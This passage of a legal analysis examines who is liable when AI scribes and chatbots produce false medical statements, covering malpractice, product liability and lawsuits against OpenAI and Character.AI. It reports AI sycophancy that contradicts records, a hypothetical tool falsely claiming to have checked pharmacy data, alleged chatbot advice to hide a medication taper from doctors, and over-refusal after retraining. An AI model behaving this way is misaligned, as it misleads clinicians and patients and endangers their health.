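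An output that contradicts the patient's record is different, because the doctor can usually open the same record. The same is true of general medical knowledge. When the GPT models wrote letters telling people to switch from a brand-name drug to its generic equivalent for safety, they contradicted something a doctor should know too. A knowingly false output may therefore be worse for the doctor than a fabricated one, mainly because the doctor is at fault for missing available information.

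The doctor's own prompt can also affect liability. The test by Geduk and colleagues showed that models may drop a correct diagnosis when the prompt suggests a wrong one, so a doctor who suggests an answer and gets it back has learned very little. Jurors could find it unreasonable to treat this agreement as a second opinion, at least once doctors generally know that models behave this way. A doctor who asked a neutral question would be in a better position, even if the answer was equally false.

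Warnings affect what a doctor should know. If a hospital has told its staff that an AI scribe sometimes invents allergy entries, a doctor who relies on such an entry without checking it looks careless. A general notice that AI can make mistakes does less to show carelessness, because it doesn't indicate which lines to check. Mello and Guha add that patients may find it hard to prove that a doctor should have known an output was unreliable for a particular patient, because models perform better for some groups of patients than for others.

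### The allergy case again

Hashimoto and colleagues write that courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blame a tool, and that judges have expected doctors to verify critical information independently. A penicillin allergy is critical information, and a doctor can ask the patient about it in seconds. The doctor starts in a weak position in every variant, but the arguments differ.

In variant A, the record contained nothing about allergies and the model invented the line. The patient's expert would say the doctor should have asked about allergies. Checking the record would have helped less because it listed no allergy, although a blank field might have prompted the doctor to ask. If the patient was unconscious and no relative was available, the doctor could argue that no reasonable check would have revealed the allergy, so any carelessness did not cause the injury. The patient's lawyer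 could reply that a doctor who knew the allergy status was unknown would have chosen a different antibiotic.

Variant B is worse for the doctor. The record listed the allergy, and the doctor's own mistaken remark led the model to contradict it. Opening the record would have prevented the injury, so causation is simple. The doctor can hardly claim to have relied on software that only repeated the doctor's view. Proof that the model had the allergy in its input adds almost nothing to the case against the doctor, because the record already shows what the doctor could have found. That proof may matter more to a claim against the vendor, where the learned intermediary rule raises the separate question of whether the doctor's role shields the manufacturer.

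The doctor in variant C has the best excuse, because the software's output stated that it had already checked the pharmacy records. The strength of that excuse depends on what the doctor knew about the product. If the hospital's training had explained that the software could not reach those records, the doctor should have disbelieved the statement. If the software did retrieve some outside records, the statement was plausible. Causation depends partly on whether the pharmacy had a record of the allergy. If it had none, a real check would not have helped, but without the false assurance the doctor might have asked the patient.

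These are all predictions. Healthcare Dive reported in 2026 that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, though Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer it interviewed, cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero".

### Signing an invented line

The doctor's signature matters especially because hospitals and regulators tend to treat AI text as a draft until a clinician has reviewed it. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance, cites Ontario's privacy guidance, which requires a review for accuracy before the text enters the medical record. It also cites Royal Devon, an English hospital trust that tells patients its clinicians will always review the notes. The analysis argues that draft status shifts risk because the clinician's review turns the machine's output into a matter of professional liability.

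American rules support the same conclusion. Health lawyer Dan Silverboard, interviewed in Shryock (2026), *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?*, says a Texas statute requires providers who record visits with AI to verify that the record is accurate. He also says that several states make the professional ultimately responsible for accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation, and he advises doctors to document whether they followed it and why.

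A doctor who signs a draft without reading it would have a poor defence whether the false line was invented or contradicted information the model had. A doctor who read the draft carefully but missed a plausible invention would have a better defence. However, careful reading uses some of the time that the scribe was meant to save. In *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, an analysis of online discussions among clinicians, one commenter warns that "as soon as you hit sign, that hallucination becomes your responsibility", and another observes that payment for productivity discourages proofreading.

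Some doctors also trust drafts they cannot check. *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* describes a physician who assumed that the scribe was accurate even for visits in languages the physician did not speak. An expert witness could criticize that reliance without knowing how the model produced its errors. A doctor who later read the signed note would have a better excuse for relying on it.

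A San Diego lawsuit concerns similar false lines, but it is not a malpractice case. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports that a patient, Jose Saucedo, filed the proposed class action in California's Superior Court in late November 2025. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that Saucedo alleges a Sharp clinic used the AI scribe Abridge to record his July appointment without telling him. He learned of the recording from his notes. In the complaint, he says that Abridge automatically added statements to charts that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", when neither had happened, and estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients.

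The claims rest on California's privacy laws, which require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its recording. Saucedo does not need to show a physical injury or a breach of the medical standard of care. The allegations also do not establish that a language model made up the consent line. An unsigned online report, *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*, quotes the complaint as calling the line "boilerplate" and alleging that the defendants knew they had no reliable process for obtaining consent. If that is right, the line may have come from a template that people wrote, and the relevant knowledge would be theirs. Sharp has declined to comment. TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* reports that patients filed a similar suit in federal court in April 2026, also over recording without consent.

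### Following the AI and overruling it

A doctor can face a claim for following a wrong AI recommendation or for ignoring a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, attributes this dilemma to uneven adoption. Medical AI is not yet in customary use, and doctors are not yet negligent for failing to use it, so custom gives them little guidance. The review also cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service, has received its first claims identifying AI as a possible factor. In the US, the American Medical Association is seeking legislation to protect clinicians, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

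Because there are so few real verdicts, researchers have studied mock jurors. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues used two hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed lung cancer. They randomly assigned more than 1,300 ordinary people to one of five conditions, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One condition did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made errors.

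| Brain-bleed case: what the mock jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleed; no AI | just over 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI found it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI, again a higher share than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that is always right. The error rate in the table is the *false omission rate*, the share of scans marked clear by the AI that contain an abnormality. Participants who learned this rate presumably saw the miss more as a sign of a hard case than of carelessness. Bettelheim reports that jurors were also less likely to rule against the physician when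 they had data on the AI's errors.

A follow-up study in *Nature Health* in March 2026 varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes 282 participants who each read one of two versions of the brain-bleed case, both with a scan that the AI correctly flagged. The radiologist read the scan only after the AI flagged it in one version, and both before and after seeing the AI's result in the other. Nearly 75% of participants given the single-read version found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% of those given the double-read version. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the patient in the case received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse.

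These experiments mostly measure how overruling a correct AI affects a clinician's liability. None involved an AI that fabricated something or contradicted information it held. In the closest condition, the AI also missed the bleed. This gave the radiologist little protection, since the six-point drop from the version without AI could easily be chance with roughly 260 people in each condition. That condition also differs from the allergy case, because the radiologist had looked at the same scan and the scenario did not depend on the AI misleading anyone. The second look would be easier to apply there, since a doctor could establish the patient's allergies before opening the AI's draft, then compare the two.

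Another set of experiments included scenarios in which a doctor followed AI advice and the patient was harmed. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer ran the original with 2,000 US adults (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). Tacconelli and colleagues repeated it in 2023 and 2024, and their analysis covered 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

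The US adults gave doctors an average score of 5.45 for accepting a standard recommendation and 4.74 for rejecting one. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, the averages were 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, which the researchers treated as equivalent. A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had recommended something else. The treatment and the injury were the same in both cases, so overruling the AI slightly lowered the doctor's score.

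The German doctors matter because a German court would rely on someone like them as its expert. They rated the reasonableness of accepting standard advice at 6.03 and of rejecting it at 5.31, and they considered accepting non-standard advice about as reasonable as accepting standard advice. Using these ratings to justify relying on a false allergy line would be risky, because a chemotherapy dose is a judgement on which careful doctors may differ, whereas a patient's allergy is a fact that someone can look up or ask about. Each participant also rated one written decision, without the days of expert testimony and argument of a real trial.

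Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins who found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They attributed this to a perception that the human operator controls the technology. Bernstein worries that doctors will respond to this liability risk by ordering extra scans and tests whenever an AI disagrees with them, which would raise costs and cause patients needless anxiety.

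### The hospital's responsibility

Under *vicarious liability*, a hospital can be liable for its staff's negligence even if the hospital did nothing wrong. This normally covers employees, but Hall explains that courts increasingly extend it to independent doctors whom patients reasonably believe work for the hospital. If the doctor who signed the false allergy line was negligent, the hospital may therefore have to pay too. The hospital's liability depends on the doctor's, so the kind of AI error matters no more here than it does to the doctor's own liability.

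A hospital also has its own duties, and the kind of error matters more to those. Hashimoto and colleagues write that hospitals must vet an AI system before adopting it, monitor its performance and withdraw it if it performs badly. They advise hospitals to examine the types of errors a system makes as well as the error rate. In variant A, a patient could ask why the hospital used a system that required an allergy line even when the record had no allergy information. In variant B, the model had received the record, so the question is whether the hospital had tested how the model handled a doctor's mistaken remark. Variant C would be the hardest for the hospital to explain, because a hospital should know which records its software can access.

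Evidence about these choices can disappear when the vendor updates the product. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello recommends that hospitals document exactly which model version and software package they use. She also recommends the most intensive monitoring for the riskiest tools. Her advice is especially relevant to scribes, because AI transcription tools in their current form are not regulated medical devices in the US (Gerke and colleagues, *Liability risks of ambient clinical workflows with artificial intelligence*, 2025).

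Mello and Guha describe *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which patients alleged that the hospital had harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because the software managed administrative functions. A patient might make the same argument about an AI scribe, which also does clerical work. But a note that determines which antibiotic the patient receives is closer to medical care, and a court could well treat the claim as malpractice.

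Contracts determine how much of the cost the hospital can pass on to the developer. Mello and Guha suggest that a hospital should negotiate for the developer to pay for errors in the model's output, while the hospital pays for poor deployment or misuse. Such a clause would be hard to apply to Variant B, because the developer could call the doctor's leading remark misuse and the hospital could call the model's agreement an output error. Silverboard says that many existing contracts require a physician's sign-off and broadly disclaim the vendor's liability.

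It is unclear how far hospitals' responsibility will grow. Hall, one of the restatement's three lead drafters, explains that an institution owes reasonable care to the extent that it makes or actively reviews medical decisions. By design, the restatement does not require hospitals to supervise doctors' decisions in real time. AI allows much more detailed involvement in those decisions as they are made, and Hall leaves open whether this will push the law towards broader institutional liability.

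### Informed consent

A patient may also complain that nobody told them about the AI. Mello notes that patients who feel inadequately informed can add a consent claim to a malpractice claim. Informed consent requires a doctor to explain a proposed treatment, its risks and benefits, and the reasonable alternatives. Hashimoto and colleagues argue that, depending on the tool, an ethical discussion should likely also cover the AI's role, its possible errors and the doctor's ability to override it. Their argument concerns good practice and does not establish that a court would find a doctor liable for not mentioning the AI.

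Such a claim would probably not help the patient much in the allergy case. The patient would normally have to show that proper disclosure would have changed the treatment decision, and few people would refuse an antibiotic because software had drafted a note. The claim could be stronger if an AI recommended an unusual operation and the surgeon could not explain why. The patient could usually bring the claim only against the doctor. Hall reports that courts consistently hold that hospitals are not responsible for obtaining consent to a physician's treatment. He calls this position "retrograde", but the restatement accepts it because the case law is so uniform.

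Consent to a scribe's recording is a separate matter, as the Sharp suit illustrates. In *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, Gerke and Simon (2025) recommend ways to handle it. Telling patients about the scribe can also give them a reason to read what it wrote. In *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, Gefen (2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter.

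## When is a false output a defect in a product?

An injured patient can sue the company that made the software as well as the doctor who relied on it. Strict product liability is attractive for a claim against the company because the patient does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The classic American version is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an older American Law Institute text reproduced in LSU Law's *Products Liability*. Section 402A makes a business liable for physical harm caused by a product it sells "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" if the product reaches the user without substantial change. The seller is liable even if it took "all possible care" and the injured person never bought anything from it.

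If a vendor's software drafts "no known drug allergies" and the patient then suffers anaphylaxis, the patient must prove that the software counts as a product, that it was defective when the vendor supplied it, and that the defect caused the anaphylaxis. The patient does not have to prove knowledge or carelessness, so there is no need to show that the model held the right answer, and the vendor gains nothing by proving that nobody at the company expected the error.

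Two details of section 402A could complicate a patient's claim against a software vendor. The doctor, rather than the patient, used the software, and the American Law Institute expressed no opinion on whether the rule protects people other than users and consumers. Courts have since extended it to many bystanders, so this objection probably would not defeat the claim. The requirement that the product reach the user "without substantial change" is a bigger problem. Hospitals may write their own templates and choose which records the software can read, so a vendor could argue that the hospital introduced the fault.

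### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

A product has a manufacturing defect when one unit departs from the maker's own design, like a single cracked bottle in a good batch. Software rarely has this kind of defect because every copy is the same, though a hospital might receive a corrupted version. For a false output, a court would more naturally ask whether the design was defective, because the vendor chose to build a product that generates text partly at random. A patient could still try arguing that each output is a separate unit and that the false allergy line is the cracked bottle. This argument has some appeal because the line might appear in only one draft in a thousand.

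Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and in many states patients must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The main suits over ChatGPT's medical advice are in California, which allows either test. Under California's risk-utility test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

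A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn about a danger that was known or could have been known from the science of the time. The maker's knowledge therefore matters somewhat even in strict liability, although the patient needs to prove only that the maker could have known. Warnings about AI are hard to write. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* says that developers must disclose known failures and uncertainty without overstating the risks or making the product less useful.

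Each variant of the allergy case could support at least one of these claims.

| Variant | Likely defect | What the patient would point to |
|---|---|---|
| A: the model invented the line | Design | A template that lets the model write "allergies not documented" |
| B: the model agreed with the doctor and contradicted the record | Design | An automatic comparison of the draft with the allergy list |
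| C: the model falsely stated that it had checked pharmacy records | Design | A comparison of such statements with the log of searches the software made |
| D: the vendor's tests had shown the fault | Warning, and any design defect from A, B or C | The test results, and the vendor's failure to pass them on |

Variant C might also fall under section 402B, which makes sellers strictly liable for public misrepresentations about the character or quality of their goods, even innocent ones. An advertisement claiming that the software checks pharmacy records would fit that rule well, but a sentence the software shows to one doctor fits less well because the American Law Institute left open whether the section covers statements to individuals.

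### How the kind of error affects proof

The patient doesn't have to prove what the model represented as true, but doing so could help prove a design defect. Suppose the patient's expert gives the software the same record without the doctor's mistaken remark, and it correctly drafts "allergic to penicillin". The expert can then testify that the product could already use the allergy list and that the vendor only had to stop a casual remark from overriding it, which would make a safer design look feasible.

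The patient's case may also be stronger because checking the drafts would take doctors little time. Suppose the software drafts a million notes a year, 100 of which contradict a listed allergy. An automatic comparison with the list catches all 100 but also flags 4,900 harmless drafts. If a doctor needs one minute to dismiss each false alarm, the check takes about 82 hours of doctors' time a year across all hospitals using the product. A jury would probably consider that reasonable to prevent even one case of anaphylaxis.

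The vendor replies that a correct answer to one prompt is not a design. It sells one product for many tasks, and a change that prevents this injury might cause others. The drug-name experiment by Chen and colleagues supports both sides. Further training made GPT-4o-mini refuse every false request, so a fix existed, but the model then also refused a quarter of the legitimate ones. A hospital might reasonably reject such a product. Checking the model's draft against the allergy list avoids this problem because it does not change the model.

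The vendor can also argue that the fix did not exist when it sold the product. Lanphear, a Reed Smith lawyer who writes from the defence side, notes that following the state of the art is evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that a product was not defective. The date of sale matters because models improve quickly. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant, announced in May 2026, reduced factual problems in health answers by 71%. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that plaintiffs in strict liability cases may use a manufacturer's later improvements as evidence, but this improvement would not prove that OpenAI could have made it in 2024.

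A fabricated output, unlike a knowingly false one, might seem to suggest that no fix was available. When no known method can remove an error, the patient cannot point to a safer version of the product. A comment to section 402A covers products that nobody yet knows how to make safe, such as the rabies vaccine of the time, which could have serious side effects but prevented a fatal disease. A seller who prepares such a product properly and gives proper warnings is not strictly liable. Courts have mostly applied the comment to drugs and other medical products, but a vendor might ask them to extend it to language models.

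That request should fail in variant A. The vendor may be unable to guarantee that a model never invents an allergy history, but it can let the model leave the line blank or state that the record contains no information. Variant A may be the easiest design case of the four, because a better template could fix the problem.

Whether an output was fabricated or knowingly false does not reliably show whether a safer design existed. It matters more whether the software had something to check the output against. It can check a statement about allergies against the patient's allergy list, and a claim to have searched pharmacy records against the search log. It has no such record for an answer about whether a new pain is serious, regardless of whether the model guessed or suppressed a better answer.

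Where checking is impossible, the patient can still argue that the warning was inadequate or that the vendor should not have sold the product for that use. For example, a vendor could sell a scribe that drafts everything except the allergy section, which a nurse would fill in. The defence would then have to show that automating the allergy section was worth the added danger, which is much harder than defending AI scribes as a whole.

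### Whether software and its words are a product

Product liability law helps the patient only if the software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when eating wild mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas and expression in it. The judges feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. The readers' negligence claim also failed because the court found that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy.

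Courts had already reached the opposite result for aeronautical charts. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same appeals court upheld strict liability against Jeppesen, a publisher of pilots' charts, after a plane crashed, even though Jeppesen had accurately reproduced a faulty government procedure for approaching the runway. The *Winter* judges distinguished the charts as highly technical tools, like a compass, and compared the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. They suggested that software might be treated like the charts if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

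An allergy line drafted by a model is much closer to an aeronautical chart than to the mushroom encyclopedia, because it is specific data that a professional acts on directly rather than reads for its ideas. A chatbot's general explanation of penicillin allergy is more like the encyclopedia. *Brocklesby* also suggests that a vendor could be liable when its model accurately copies someone else's mistake.

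Personal advice from a chatbot falls between the two. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), the legal scholars Etkin and Joralemon argue that such advice differs from a medical website because the chatbot tailors its answer to the user's prompt, may comply with an illogical request despite having the knowledge to reject it, and lets the patient question its reasoning. Patients also struggle to tell its answers from a doctor's. These differences weaken the comparison with a book, but they also make the chatbot look more like a service, which strict liability does not normally cover.

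Hogan Lovells reports that courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, particularly when it gives information or advice. Lanphear thinks this reluctance is fading, though recent courts have reasoned in different ways. In litigation over teenagers' use of social media, a federal court in California compared individual features, such as parental controls, with physical products. In 2024, a Florida federal court treated the whole dating app Grindr as a product, partly because its maker had designed, mass-marketed and profited from it. Lanphear objects that the same is true of books and newspapers. Other courts allow claims about how software works but dismiss claims about what it expresses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive avoids much of this dispute by expressly covering software.

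The distinction between content and design is hard to apply to a language model because a flaw in its design does harm through the words it produces. A patient in variant A who argued only that a sentence was false would lose, as the mushroom eaters did. The claim would be stronger if the patient blamed a template that required an allergy statement even when the record contained none. In variant B, the patient could blame training that rewarded agreement. Knowing the cause of the falsehood can therefore help the patient present it as a design problem, even though the model's knowledge is not an element of the claim.

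### The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The most important ruling on chatbots so far came from a federal court in Florida in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that Character.AI was a service and that strict product liability covered neither services nor ideas (motion quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026).

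Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its alleged failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. Etkin and Joralemon add that she did so despite the disclaimers in the company's terms of service. Patients suing over false medical statements could cite the ruling, but would have to identify a feature of the product that produced the statements.

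The ruling's authority is limited. Conway assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and decided only that the case could continue. The parties settled in January 2026 before any appeals court had reviewed her reasoning, and California's state courts do not have to follow it.

### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies also relied on the First Amendment, comparing the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that Conway rejected this argument. She wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the question open. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Barrett doubted whether algorithmic output that does not carry out a human's choices is protected. Tech Justice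 Law, whose lawyers acted for Garcia, overstates the ruling by describing it as a finding that chatbot outputs are not protected speech because no human intended them.

The free-speech defence is weak in the allergy case because a false entry in one patient's record contributes almost nothing to public debate, and a rule against it would hardly restrict what anyone can read. The defence is stronger for a chatbot that answers general questions about medicine, because users may have a right to receive that information whoever or whatever wrote it. Making the developer strictly liable for every wrong answer would raise the same concern the judges had in *Winter*.

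Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Lanphear expects it to have limited application, because the model itself produces the output. The kind of error could make some difference, because a vendor could say that a false allergy entry came from someone else if the model copied it from another hospital's notes, but not easily if the model made it up or contradicted the notes. *Garcia* is doubtful authority on this point. ArentFox Schiff reports that the ruling also rejected a Section 230 defence, but the core arguments that George Mason University quotes from the motion concern free speech and state law.

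### The suits against OpenAI

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. Most of the allegations concerned suicide, delusions and other psychological harm. The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Suits over medical advice followed, and their allegations remain unproven. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided in any of these cases whether ChatGPT is a product.

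Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued in July 2026, and ArentFox Schiff reports that his case has joined the coordinated proceeding. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), GPT-4o told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in a recliner and move little. On July 13, 2025, hours after the model told him tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous", he had a massive pulmonary embolism, with clots in both lungs. His doctors thought immobility had caused it, and one wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

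Winters' lawyers list sycophancy as a design defect and also blame diagnoses and explanations that the model hallucinated, without trying to separate fabricated from knowingly false outputs. Strict liability lets them plead both. They propose a safer design that ends dangerous medical conversations, as they say OpenAI's software already did for copyright requests. The comparison is not very convincing, because recognising that reassurance about groin pain is wrong takes medical judgement, unlike recognising a request for song lyrics.

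Winters' chat history is better evidence. When he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024, the model told him when to seek medical attention and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. He alleges that such advice became rarer as his conversations grew longer. If he is right, the product could already give the safer answer, and the question is why it did so less often. An expert could test this by giving GPT-4o the same symptoms in a new conversation, if OpenAI has kept the model. Winters has asked the court to order that GPT-4o be destroyed or no longer offered. Destroying it would make such tests impossible for other plaintiffs.

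The complaint has gaps that the defence will probably use. Its paragraph on consumer expectations is about chatbots that encourage delusions during a mental health crisis, but Winters says he was injured in a different way. Causation may be even harder to prove. Lanphear thinks disputing it is perhaps the strongest defence in AI health cases, because users often have existing illnesses and other sources of information. Winters had been ill since 2022, and people at his church had urged him to go to hospital. His lawyers respond that the model encouraged him to distrust that advice.

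To show what OpenAI knew, Winters cites its safety document for GPT-4o, in which the company acknowledged that emotional overreliance and health applications needed more research. He also alleges that safety staff had warned the company, and that it knew how many people used ChatGPT for medical advice. This supports a claim that OpenAI should have given a stronger warning than "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info." It is weaker evidence that the company knew the model would tell someone with a blood clot to stay at home. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

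Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott sued OpenAI in May 2026 over the death of their son Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student. He died in May 2025 from a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* alleges that ChatGPT coached him to combine kratom with Xanax and recommended a lethal dose. Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT's Advice Led to Son's Overdose Death* reports that, according to the complaint, the chatbot had also warned him that mixing Xanax with other sedatives or opioids could be dangerous. The model evidently had some of the relevant information, which would make its advice reckless by human standards. The advice would be a knowingly false output only if the model also stated that the combination was safe.

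The parents have unusually direct evidence of an alternative design. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* describes a screenshot in which an earlier version of ChatGPT refused to answer Nelson's questions about recreational drugs. The complaint alleges that OpenAI changed the instructions when it launched GPT-4o, telling the model to inform users about such topics without trying to change their minds. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* reports the allegation that OpenAI knowingly weakened its safeguards. The plaintiffs' lawyers also say the company knew people were using ChatGPT to decide how urgently they needed care.

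OpenAI can argue that refusing every drug question is also dangerous. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) distinguishes reducing harm from giving instructions, and treats explaining how to test a drug for fentanyl as a safety function. A total refusal would withhold that explanation from people who will take the drug anyway. The plaintiffs would do better to propose a narrower design that answers questions about testing and overdose symptoms but refuses to recommend recreational doses. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version Nelson used is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

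The third case of death or serious injury is that of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that she died in February 2026 from sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, after reducing her dose of the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine. Her parents sued OpenAI in late October. According to the complaint, as reported in the Israeli news site ynet's *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"; גואטה, 2026), Wan feared that the drug was affecting her speech before job interviews. GPT-4o allegedly gave her a plan to go from 400 milligrams a day to zero in 25 days, told her to hide it from her doctors, and encouraged her to continue when she had seizures.

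The parents allege that the plan contradicted the drug's approved guidance. If the model could state that guidance correctly when asked a neutral question, the plan might qualify as knowingly false, at least where it presented the taper as safe. But the length of the taper may not be enough to prove that, because the US label advises reducing lamotrigine over at least two weeks. The more damaging allegations therefore concern the secrecy and the seizures. According to ynet, the parents say that suitable safeguards could have prevented the death. This claim is about the product's design and does not depend on what OpenAI knew. The company has again said that the version is no longer available and that it has improved its responses. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested whether the taper contributed to her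 death, and people with epilepsy can die this way while taking their medicine.

### Warning the doctor or warning the patient

Winters, Nelson and Wan consulted the chatbot themselves. When a doctor uses the software instead, the vendor can also raise the *learned intermediary rule* as a defence. Courts developed this rule for prescription drugs. A drug company normally satisfies its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient and can explain the risks. If the doctor fails to pass the warning on, the patient's claim is against the doctor, for malpractice or lack of informed consent.

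Etkin and Joralemon argue that the rule works differently depending on who receives the AI's advice. If the software advises a doctor, for example by flagging drug interactions in a patient's record, the doctor still exercises independent judgement, and the rule may protect the developer from claims that it failed to warn the patient. If a chatbot advises the patient directly, the reason for that protection disappears because there is no doctor in between, and the company owes its duty to the patient. They consider it unsettled whether strict liability, negligence or another theory will define that duty.

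The rule fits imperfectly even when a doctor is involved. A June 2026 paper, *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, points out that the rule assumes the doctor is well placed to evaluate the product's risks. When the product fabricates a fluent chain of evidence, the developer is better placed than a busy doctor to detect the failure. That argument is strongest when the doctor has no independent record to consult. In variant B, the doctor could have opened the allergy list, so the usual reason for relying on an intermediary still holds.

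The rule concerns warnings, so the patient can normally still claim that the design was defective. It also protects the vendor only if its warning to the doctor was adequate. In variant D, the vendor knew from its own tests that the software produced false allergy lines. If it told doctors only that AI can make mistakes, it withheld the information they most needed, and the doctors' involvement should not protect it. A licence may offer the vendor more protection against a negligence claim. Hogan Lovells reports that in *Sampson v. HeartWise*, the heart-screening case, the licence gave the clinic final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, and the court held that the developer owed no duty of care on those matters.

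A patient may also take a chatbot's advice while under a doctor's care, as Wan allegedly did. The advice never passes through the doctor, so the doctor is not an intermediary. Etkin and Joralemon think such use could still create a new duty for doctors. They cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medicines because of its answers. If courts come to see this as a foreseeable risk, a doctor who never asks about chatbots could fall below the standard of care. Doctors already have to ask what patients are taking, but that question may miss a medicine that a patient has stopped or is thinking of stopping. Etkin and Joralemon recommend that doctors ask every patient directly whether they have used a chatbot for advice about their medicines or symptoms.

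## When does the law treat a false statement as knowing, and whose knowledge counts?

Unlike strict product liability, which requires no proof of knowledge, most misrepresentation law classifies false statements by what the speaker knew or believed. An injured patient who sues under it must show which category applies.

### The law's grades of false statement

The usual starting point is an English case, *Derry v. Peek* (1889). A tramway company's directors issued a prospectus saying that the company had the right to run its trams by steam. The company still needed the Board of Trade's consent, which the directors took for granted and the Board mostly refused. The company failed, and Peek, who had bought shares relying on the prospectus, sued the directors for deceit. He lost in the House of Lords because the directors had honestly believed what they wrote. Lord Herschell explained that fraud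 requires a false statement made knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, meaning that the speaker does not care whether it is true. An honest belief is a defence even if it is unreasonable, although a court will find it harder to accept that a very unreasonable belief was honest.

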